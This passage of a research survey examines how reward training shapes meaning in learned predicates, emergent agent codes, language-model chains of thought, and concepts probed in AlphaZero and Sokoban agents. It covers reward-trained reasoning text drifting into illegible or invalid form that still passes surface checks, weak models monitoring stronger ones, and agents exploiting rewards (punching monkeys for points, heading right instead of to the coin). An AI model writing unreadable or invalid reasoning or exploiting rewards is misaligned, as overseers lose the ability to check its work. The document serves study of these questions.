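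A network that wrongly fired for a ladder on another platform would get the same penalty of 2.30. Since the loss can be the same for an improvement on the proxy and a new mistake, someone still has to look at the heatmap or label some screens to tell which it is.

In Skiing, it is hard to tell which of the two has happened. GPT-4o's proxy for `left_of_flag` was a narrow vertical strip, and Claude's was a set of broad horizontal bands. With Claude's proxies, GRAIL learned a diagonal region that extends uphill from the flag. Shindo and colleagues take this to mean that GRAIL discovered that "left of a flag" in Skiing means to the left and slightly ahead of it. But one could just as well call the region "time to steer right". The two meanings nearly coincide for a skier, but most people would expect only the first from the predicate's name.

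In Seaquest, Claude's proxy for `left_of_diver` faded so quickly with distance that it missed divers only a little way off. GRAIL corrected this, but the final values of `left_of_diver` stayed lower overall than those of `right_of_diver`, so an agent between two divers usually went for the one on the left. Rößler thinks that this decisiveness helped the agent collect divers faster, which would partly explain GRAIL's best Seaquest score. But `left_of_diver` should depend only on where the submarine is relative to the diver, and its value now also reflects a preference between divers, much like the `red_light` whose exact value also revealed whether the road was wet. Rößler doubts that the agent learned this preference because it helped, since the low values may be left over from Claude's proxy.

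### High scores without the rules in the full games

In the second stage the enemies return, and a neural policy learns to share control with the rules for 60 million steps. Reaching the main goal earns 20 points and anything else that scores in the game earns 1. The predicates in the action rules no longer change. Shindo and colleagues report both the average return and the number of goals per episode, where a goal means reaching the child or rescuing all six divers:

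| Agent | Kangaroo: return | Kangaroo: goals | Seaquest: return | Seaquest: goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without rules | 2589 | 0.65 | 2216 | 0 |
| BlendRL with hand-coded predicates | 5925 | 3.48 | 4706 | 0 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's proxies | 4993 | 0.66 | 334 | 1.05 |
| GRAIL with Claude's proxies | 8155 | 0.79 | 868 | 0.87 |

In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's proxies has the highest return but reaches the child less than a quarter as often as BlendRL. In Seaquest, BlendRL has the highest return but never completes a rescue. The GRAIL agents have low returns there but complete about one rescue per episode. Shindo and colleagues take the Seaquest result as a sign that GRAIL's learned concepts lead the agent to pursue goals that the other agents neglect.

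Rößler's account of the same agents makes this hard to accept, because the rules had almost no influence on what the agents did. In Kangaroo, the neural policy had learned to punch monkeys for a steady supply of points. One of the rules for dividing control gives it to the action rules when no danger is near, and training had lowered that rule's weight to 0.01. The Seaquest agents also mainly followed their neural policy, and Rößler considers the action rules' contribution to the rescues rather insignificant.

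The results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was about 4,600 for GRAIL's return of 8,155 in Kangaroo, and 0.98 for the 0.87 rescues in Seaquest. With only three runs per agent, it isn't clear that the differences between agents would appear again if the experiment were repeated. They also can't show much about `left_of_ladder`, which hardly affected the score.

The second stage is more informative about predicates such as `close_by_monkey`, which appear in the rules that divide control. GRAIL learned these predicates then, using proxies and a reward that came mostly from the neural policy. Training such a predicate by reward should shift its meaning towards "the neural policy does better here", and Rößler's heatmaps look very much like that. The learned `close_by_monkey` fired even when the monkey was one floor above. The agent had learned to wait at the right edge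 of the screen for the next monkey to climb down, and the broader predicate kept the neural policy in control while it waited. In Seaquest, `close_by_enemy` fired across almost the whole screen, even for distant enemies.

Shindo and colleagues describe the same Seaquest predicate quite differently, saying that it stretches sideways to allow for enemies that come in from both edges. They call this adjustment "well-aligned with the task's demands". Both descriptions may fit the heatmap, but a reader can't use a predicate that is true almost everywhere to judge whether an enemy is close. The neural policy was also in control most of the time, which supports Rößler's reading.

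Another predicate, `close_by_throwncoconut`, matched its proxy almost perfectly. The agent punched the monkeys before they could throw anything, so the predicate never became relevant and only the alignment loss shaped it. Close agreement with a definition can therefore mean that playing the game had no effect on the predicate.

### Who supplied the meaning

The GRAIL paper describes its method as autonomous concept grounding, but an anonymous referee objects to that description in *Review of "GRAIL"*, published in *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*. In the referee's view, the agent learns where on the screen `left_of` should be true but doesn't learn that the predicate is about being on the left. People and language models settled that meaning in advance by choosing the list of predicates, writing rules in which `left_of` leads to going right, and providing a proxy with the same name.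 The referee would rather call the method "environment-specific calibration" of meanings that come from a language model.

The objection is largely right, and it also affects how to interpret the reward-only agents. Their training dropped the alignment loss but kept the predicates and rules that a language model had written. In Seaquest, `left_of_diver` leads to going right, `right_of_diver` to going left, and two more predicates to going up and down. Each of the four leads to a different action, and its network receives only the offset from a diver. Training on reward therefore has a good chance of producing the intended meanings, but much of that is due to the rules. An agent that also had to learn its rules would not have this help.

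The referee also faults the paper for invoking the symbol grounding problem without discussing Harnad. GRAIL takes its definitions from a language model, which itself works with symbols, so the question of where their meaning comes from applies to GRAIL too. But an engineer who only wants `left_of` to mean "left of" needn't mind borrowing the definition. The referee does not object to using a language model either, provided that the paper is clear about what the model contributes.

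The referee recommended a major revision. In November 2026, *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* listed the decision as "Minor Revision" and showed no revised version.

One of the referee's suggestions is to shuffle the proxies, so that some predicates are pulled towards the wrong definition, and train the agents again. This would show how much the proxies contribute. Swapping the proxies for `left_of_ladder` and `right_of_ladder` in Kangaroo would be particularly useful. Both definitions restrict the predicate to roughly the correct platform, so the swap would keep that information and reverse only the direction. The fixed rules and the reward would push the predicates back towards their intended meanings, because an agent that confuses left and right walks away from the ladder.

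If such agents still learned to reach the child as the alignment weight faded, the language model's main contribution would be to identify which ladder counts, and the rules and reward would be enough for the agents to learn left from right. If the agents kept walking the wrong way, learning the direction would depend on the proxy too, and reward would have done little more than refine a meaning that the language model had supplied.

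## Symbols that agents invent or alter when only success is rewarded

In Kangaroo, fixed rules determined how `left_of_ladder` was used, and training could change only the conditions under which it was true. But when two programs develop a code to solve a task together, training can change both what a signal stands for and how the programs respond to it. Training can do the same to the words a language model writes when it reasons before answering, although those words start with the meanings people gave them.

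### Two objects and two signals

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest such task, the *signalling game*, in 1969. A sender sees an object and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and picks an object. If the receiver picks the object the sender saw, both earn a point. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) counts this game among the foundations of research on how agents develop languages.

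Suppose the objects are an apple and a pear, equally common, and the signals are 0 and 1. Two codes earn a point every time:

| Object | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | 1 |
| Pear | 1 | 0 |

The sender has four ways to assign signals to objects, and the receiver has four ways to read them, which makes 16 combinations. Two always succeed, and two always fail because the receiver reads each signal as the wrong object. In the other 12, at least one agent ignores what it sees, and these combinations succeed half the time.

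Both agents act at random at first. If the sender happens to send 0 for an apple and the receiver happens to pick the apple, training makes both moves more likely, and a small lead for one code tends to grow. Neither code has an advantage at the start, so which one wins depends on luck. The ladder program could swap left and right for the same reason once it learned its own rules. Here, though, neither code is a mistake, and the same is true of the words of Steels's robots.

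Success doesn't guarantee that two agents use the code in the same way. Suppose A and B take turns sending 0 or 1 to indicate an apple or a pear. A sends 0 for an apple, B sends 1 for an apple, and each reads the other's signals correctly. Every round succeeds, although 0 stands for an apple when A sends it and for a pear when A receives it. Adding a third agent, C, that plays with both rules this out if each agent reads a signal the same way whoever sends it. A and B must then send the same signal for an apple, or C would misread one of them. The same is true of every pair, so all three must send the same signals and read them as they send them. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies this gap between coordination and shared meaning, using agents that act in separate environments and share almost nothing except the signal and the reward.

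### Codes that work but are hard to read

By 2017, several studies had reported that agents trained only to succeed at a task developed languages that people could interpret. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examined when this happens. Its game has 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as "dotted". One agent, A-bot, sees an object. The other, Q-bot, can't see it and has to find out two of its attributes, for example colour and then shape. In each of two rounds, Q-bot sends one symbol and A-bot replies with one. Q-bot then guesses the two attributes. Both agents get a reward of 1 if both attributes are right and −10 otherwise.

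The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, with three sets of restrictions:

| Q-bot's symbols | A-bot's symbols | A-bot remembers round one | Success in training | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, A-bot mostly ignored the questions and gave every object something like a serial number. The pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both stood for a filled red triangle. The code was useless for new objects because they had no number yet.

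The agents did not use the second vocabulary as a readable language, although it seems ideal for one, with three symbols for asking about the three attributes and 12 for naming their values. Instead, Q-bot used its first symbol to tell A-bot which pair of attributes it wanted. A-bot then used its two answers together to pick out one of the 16 possible combinations, so its second answer could not be understood without the first.

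In the last version, A-bot couldn't tell the first round from the second, so each symbol had to work the same way in both. Q-bot now used X to ask for the colour and Y to ask for the shape. A-bot's answer 1 meant "blue" after X and "triangle" after Y. This code is *compositional*, meaning that its parts have their own meanings and combine in a regular way. The test set had only about 13 objects, but the improvement is too large for a few cases to explain.

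A reader needs a dictionary of 15 entries to understand even this code. Q-bot's three symbols could stand for the three attributes in 6 ways, and A-bot's four symbols could stand for the four values of each attribute in 24 ways, so $6 \times 24^3 = 82{,}944$ codes would have the same structure and bring the same reward. The restrictions gave the agents' language a human structure but did not affect which symbol meant what.

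### Agents that can talk about noise

The agents in this game received colour, shape and style as separate inputs, so they didn't have to discover those concepts. Photographs don't separate these properties. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated an earlier signalling game with photographs of 463 kinds of things, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender saw two pictures of different things and sent one of 100 symbols to indicate which was the target. The receiver saw the same pictures in random order and tried to pick the target. Both agents received each picture as 4,096 numbers from a vision network that other researchers had trained to recognise objects.

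To find out what the agents had learned, Bouchacourt and Baroni measured the similarity of every pair of pictures inside the sender, inside the receiver and in the original input, then correlated the results. In the 96 of 100 training runs that succeeded, the correlation between sender and receiver averaged 0.98, but each agent's correlation with the input was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 inside the sender. The similarity between a picture of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 inside the sender.

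Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on photographs still picked the right image 95% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's most likely symbol changed when the other image became the target. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two inputs. Two people could play the same way by agreeing on one word for the brighter picture and another for the darker one, without recognising what either picture showed. Bouchacourt and Baroni couldn't say which features their agents compared.

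In a harder version, the sender and the receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of things. This should favour symbols for kinds of things, such as "beaver", over symbols for brightness. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and the best run scored 83% on new photographs and 87% on noise.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) finds the earlier result unsurprising, since agents can succeed by encoding each image's low-level details as a kind of checksum. In its game, the receiver has to find the target among 128 images, so a message must carry much more information than it would to distinguish two. The study varies the vision network and the task to see what makes messages reflect what an image shows. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) criticises the usual reliance on a fixed, ready-made vision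 network because it leaves out how communication and vision shape each other.

In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025), the receiver must reconstruct the whole image, and the agents have far more possible messages than they need. Q-bot and A-bot used serial numbers under the same condition. To favour a compositional code, the framework uses *iterated learning*, in which new agents repeatedly learn the code from earlier ones. A code with regular parts is easier to pass on this way than a long list.

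### Words that start with a meaning

Many current language models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers often train them with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the final answer and nobody grades the reasoning. As with a predicate, a word in the reasoning influences the reward only through its effect on the final answer. But the model has already been trained on a vast amount of human text, so "seven" and "therefore" have their usual roles when reinforcement learning begins.

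DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes an unusually pure case. It trained R1-Zero directly from a model that had only learned to predict text, with rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the right tags. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm gave response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If 4 of the 16 are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole response, so training makes every word of a correct one more likely, including words that did nothing for the answer.

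R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the desired language. In a test on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, this reward kept language mixing stable, whereas mixing increased throughout training without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

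Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a larger loss of accuracy in a different test. They gave Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems to QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained with verifiable rewards. It mixed languages on 77.4% of them, compared with 8.8% for a related model without that training. When they blocked every English word, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. But QwQ had already learned to use English when it was blocked, whereas DeepSeek-AI's small model could adapt during training. On questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, blocking English improved the results. Li and colleagues also found less mixing in R1-Zero than in R1, at 10.9% against 27.1%, contrary to DeepSeek-AI's account. They suspect the discrepancy arose because they always had the models choose the most likely next word.

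Mixing languages makes a text harder to follow for someone who reads only one of them, but the words can keep their meanings. For example, QwQ tended to write "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero, which a bilingual reader would understand. To find out whether reward preserves meaning, researchers need text whose meaning they can check.

### Reasoning with a meaning that a program can check

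Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, built such a test from mazes. They recorded each step of A*, a standard search algorithm that finds a path by exploring cells one after another. "Create" means a cell joins the list of cells to explore, and "close" means the algorithm has finished with it. They trained small language models from scratch to write these steps and then the path. A checking program followed the steps and marked the whole text invalid if any step broke the algorithm's rules, for example by exploring a wall.

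The researchers then trained the models further on reward. One model had learned from mazes without loops, and another from mazes with randomly placed walls. They also trained a model on steps that belonged to *other* mazes, so that its text had the right form but no connection to the maze in question. The last column gives the share of correct paths whose steps were valid:

| Model and stage | Correct paths | Valid steps among correct paths |
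|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, before reward | 79.9% | 97.1% |
| Mazes without loops, after reward | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| Random walls, before reward | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls, after reward | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Steps from other mazes, before reward | 83.3% | 0% |
| Steps from other mazes, after reward | 99.5% | 0% |

Reward training preserved the meaning of the steps in the first model but weakened it in the second. The second model produced a correct path with valid steps for about 46% of all mazes before the training and only about 39% afterwards, so the decline does not come only from newly solved mazes with invalid steps. Most of the individual steps in an invalid text may still have been right, since one error makes the whole text invalid.

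The third model started with meaningless steps and never produced a valid text, yet it got the best score. Whatever it used to keep track of the maze must have been in its internal activity, not in the ordinary meaning of its steps.

A pretrained model can recover from bad examples much better. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted errors into solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The more solutions they corrupted, the worse the model did, from 43.6% with none corrupted to 13.8% with all of them. Rewarding correct answers then raised its score to about 60% in every case. After reward training, the model reached 69.3% when it had started from just eight examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, compared with 60.7% from the correct solutions and 35.0% from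 no examples.

Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the layout of a solution from the examples and discovers the reasoning through training on reward. Their model had probably learned what "+" means long before, and eight false sums were too few to change that. The mazes model had no earlier meaning to rely on. But answer accuracy doesn't show whether the sums in the text became correct.

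A quick look at a model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked the reasoning of models on artificial school mathematics problems. When models answered 15-operation problems correctly but with invalid reasoning, 95% of the invalid texts passed every superficial check and failed only when the checker examined their meaning. For 23-operation problems, the share was 51.2%.

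### How illegible is the text?

The best-known examples of strange reasoning come from OpenAI's o3. Languagehat's *On Thinkish* recounts that in September 2025 researchers published some of its reasoning text, which contained phrases such as "synergy customizing illusions". In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jozdien had R1 answer 100 difficult science questions three times each and had GPT-4o score how illegible the reasoning was. The average score was 4.3, and many responses scored 7 or more, a level that included complete gibberish.

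In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but ran R1 on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Much of the gibberish therefore seems to have come from the way the first company ran the model.

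Jozdien accepted this criticism and added that the grader had sometimes given high scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, also reports that o3's behaviour was difficult to reproduce in open models and describes the limits of using language models to judge it.

Researchers can test whether a weaker model can use the text instead of asking a judge to score it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) argues for this test because people often rely on weaker models to monitor stronger ones. The test doesn't measure how readable the text is to people, since a weak model might benefit from a text that a person finds baffling.

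### Shorthand, habit or side effect

The three main explanations for strange reasoning text are that it is a useful shorthand, a leftover habit, or a side effect of something other than the reward. If it is a useful shorthand, forcing a model to write plainly will make it less capable. In the other two cases, plain writing should reduce its capability only a little.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the clearest example of shorthand, in notes the model kept while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs identify coloured mechanisms. The notes were dense but accurate, and in one of the two test set-ups Astra depended on them to carry information forward. ARC Prize's explanations show that someone who knows the game can learn to read them. But nobody tested whether the same notes in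 plain English would have worked as well, and Astra scored much higher, 99.9%, in the other set-up, which also preserved reasoning ARC Prize couldn't see.

There is also indirect evidence that shorthand can be useful. Li and colleagues examined successive stages of training in another model and found that responses that mixed languages did better than the rest of their group, so training reinforced them. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites word-by-word analyses that trace part of the improvement from reward training to the places where a model's writing differs most from its earlier style.

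Shorthand is a poor explanation for o3's "disclaim disclaim". A comment on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* points out that repeating a word is hardly efficient, and suggests that o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. This is plausible because the advantage formula reinforces a useless phrase in a correct response as much as the step that solved the problem.

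Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested directly whether models use what they write. They cut off the reasoning after each word and measured how likely the model was to give its final answer at that point:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after $k$ of the $T$ words, and JS measures the difference between two probabilities. Suppose the probability is 25% during the first half of the text and 100% during the second. The difference is 0.55 bits in the first half and 0 in the second, for an average of about 0.27. If the model was certain from the first word, the score is 0, and the reasoning served no purpose.

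In a model with 3 billion parameters, this score fell during reward training on 19 of 40 puzzle tasks. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where the model barely used its reasoning, training it to answer directly worked about as well as training it to reason first. A second score, based on whether another model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17 tasks. Yu and colleagues improved both scores without losing accuracy by adding them to the reward. That is hard to explain if the vague text had been helping the model reach its answers.

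Later stages of training can also cause side effects. One commentator attributes o3's repeated phrases mostly to its safety training, because earlier samples seem to contain fewer of them. The explanation may vary between models, and even between phrases in one text.

### One network writes and reads

A word in a chain of thought is more like a signal than like `left_of_ladder`. Kangaroo's rules stay fixed when the predicate changes, but a chain of thought is written and read by the same network, and training changes how it does both. Its writing and reading can shift together, like a sender and a receiver that move from code A to code B.

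In the signalling game, codes A and B were equally likely at first, but a pretrained model already uses words with their usual meanings. If it started writing "seven" for eight, its answers would get worse until it learned to read "seven" as eight. Developers usually also penalise a model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek-AI gave this penalty a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the words' meanings could drift a little further each time. A new predicate's network starts with random outputs, so the same penalty would preserve meaningless truth values.

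During training, Jiao and colleagues have their model write each solution together with a frozen copy of the original model, and a coin flip decides which of them writes each word. Both have to build on the same text, so a private code that the frozen copy can't follow is likely to lead to a wrong answer. The frozen copy plays much the same role as the third agent in the signalling game.

Their model solved about as many competition problems as one trained in the usual way. When it took turns with the frozen copy after each reasoning step, it kept 99.8% of its own success rate over four attempts, while the usual model kept 94.3%. The frozen copy also predicted its text slightly better, giving each piece of text an average probability of about 89% instead of 88%. The ordinary reward-trained model, which had only 4 billion parameters, therefore hadn't moved very far from its original language.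 A weaker model can also sometimes continue a text successfully without understanding it, for instance by correcting an error or solving part of the problem again.

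## Human concepts found inside agents trained only on reward

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games, and no labels for concepts such as threats or king safety. Its network still came to contain many concepts that chess players have words for. This result and similar findings in other games make up the strongest case against the claim that training on reward alone often produces meanings that are poor or that people can't recognise.

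These agents are large neural networks with no named predicates. Any concept in them is a pattern in their *activations*, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Researchers have to search for these patterns and name them afterwards.

### Reading chess concepts out of AlphaZero

A *probe* is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from a network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes on every layer of AlphaZero's network and at many stages of its training. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, the probe computes

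$$g(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ is the list of 16,384 activations after one of the network's 20 main layers, $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Training the probe on positions where the answer is known adjusts only $w$ and $b$, not AlphaZero. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer.

The probe is deliberately weak because the positions of the pieces, which are in the network's input, already determine whether the queen is in danger. A powerful classifier could work out the answer itself, so its success would not show that AlphaZero represents the concept. A weak probe succeeds only if the concept is easy to read from the network's activations. As controls, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board and trained others to predict random numbers.

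The positions came from 100,000 human games. Some labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores positions with hand-written terms such as king safety and mobility, and the rest came from 116 concepts that the researchers programmed. For Stockfish's overall score, the probes reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. (An $r^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) The probes became able to predict many concepts at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results.

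Some concepts never became readable, especially ones about pawns. Among the largest disagreements between a probe and Stockfish's overall score, White could take Black's queen in all 12 positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did. Stockfish's formula can leave out a capture in progress because its separate search will find it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes the capture into account. The probe therefore read something close to Stockfish's concept, with a difference that people could describe.

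AlphaZero gets richer feedback than the ladder program. Before each move in training, it searches through possible continuations, and its network learns to predict both who will win and which moves the search ranks highest. Still, none of this feedback refers to king safety or threats.

McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe detects only a correlation. The network might contain something that accompanies the human concept, even in new positions, or it might contain the concept but not use it. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether either is true.

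### Changing the plans of a Sokoban agent

In an *intervention*, researchers alter a network's activity and check whether its behaviour changes as expected if the network uses the concept. Bush, Chung and colleagues did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no built-in way to predict the results of its moves. It learned from reward over 250 million steps.

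Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might represent two concepts for each square of the grid. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Each layer of the network holds 32 activations per square, so a probe for one square with five possible outputs needs only 160 weights. These probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than probes that received the board itself. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes with a gap. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate.

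They then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. To make a square look like class $k$ to the rest of the network, they added the probe's weights for that class to the square's activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for the path of a box, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs of each type. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues repeated the test with random weights of similar size:

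| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, so the raw success rates slightly overstate the evidence. The gap over random weights is still large in every case, which shows that the agent acts on these concepts. Training on reward alone had produced something like "I will push this box left from here", which a person can read and change with the expected result.

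Another group, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), reported a similar result for a network of the same design in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found an internal plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. In the follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the network's 96 channels without using probes. Each channel holds one number per square, and 59 of them stored the paths of boxes or of the agent. Erasing the memory of those 59 channels at each step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

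Changing the path channels directly also steered the agent better than using the probes. For the agent's own movement, the success rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probes. Some of the probes' weight was on channels that only happened to correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict a concept well even if some of its weight is on channels that don't represent that concept.

The follow-up also found that the path channels don't give longer paths lower values, although the channels behave somewhat like estimates of how good a path is and the reward in Sokoban includes a small penalty for every step. The agent usually prefers the shorter path because the network extends paths outward from boxes and targets, and the shorter one tends to connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. Someone who had labelled the channels "value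 of this path" would have correctly predicted the agent's choice in most levels but misunderstood how the agent makes it.

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people lacked. They started from pairs of continuations in AlphaZero's search, one that it preferred and one that it considered worse, and searched for a direction in the activations that separated them:

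$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

In this formula, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations at step $t$ of the better and the worse continuation. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, keeps most entries at zero. The resulting $v$ is a candidate concept, and positions where it separates good plans from bad ones serve as examples of it.

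The next test checked whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions. It removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test compared AlphaZero's games with human games and removed 27.1% of the rest, because activations from the human games could account for those concepts about as well. The rejected vectors included familiar concepts and ones that fitted only a single position, so these figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero is opaque.

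Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept. "Correct" means that they chose AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
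| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The sample is small, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The first round may also have taught the players to expect counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers could check that examples of a concept helped the weaker version of AlphaZero more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

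AlphaZero's concepts are hard to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a slow regrouping and a pawn sacrifice, and the researchers admit that the link between the two may not be clear.

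Calling a concept "opaque" because it has no short description is too simple, since an expert can still learn it from examples, at least in part. But the expert has to be a world-class player, and an engineer couldn't write such a concept as a readable rule. AlphaZero's concepts are therefore evidence against the claim that reward produces meanings people can't recognise, although almost nobody would recognise some of them.

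### More levels, clearer features

GRAIL's reward-only agents attached `on_ladder` to the wrong ladder in Kangaroo, while the Sokoban agent learned concepts that people could read and use. One possible reason is that the Sokoban agent trained on a great variety of levels. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data is diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. With more variety, a network can no longer just memorise what to do and has to find features that carry over to new cases.

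Their agent plays CoinRun, a platform game in which it jumps over buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, two for each number, and identified eight features in each. Two of the researchers then rated the features separately. They asked whether a feature kept picking out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the agent's forecast of success made sense. Scenery, for example, shouldn't matter. The last column is the average of the four ratings at each number of levels:

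| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents succeeded more than 99% of the time on the levels they had trained on, and those trained on only 100 levels did best. Training reward therefore gave no indication of which agents had readable features, although performance on new levels did.

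The ratings are rough. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Nobody told the raters how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Researchers also tested some features by editing the network. When they made it ignore its buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% and other failures hardly changed, so the feature did represent buzzsaws. But making the buzzsaws themselves invisible raised that share to 32.20%, so the network must have had other ways to detect them.

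Later results from Pannacci and colleagues with randomly placed items, and from Rößler with the fixed ladders in Kangaroo, fit the hypothesis. But neither study varied the amount of diversity and measured the effect on the meanings. Training can also be diverse in one respect but not in another. CoinRun randomises the layout of each level but always puts the coin at the far end. Later experiments with the game produced agents that learned to move right instead of getting the coin.

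### How capable agents reveal a model of their world

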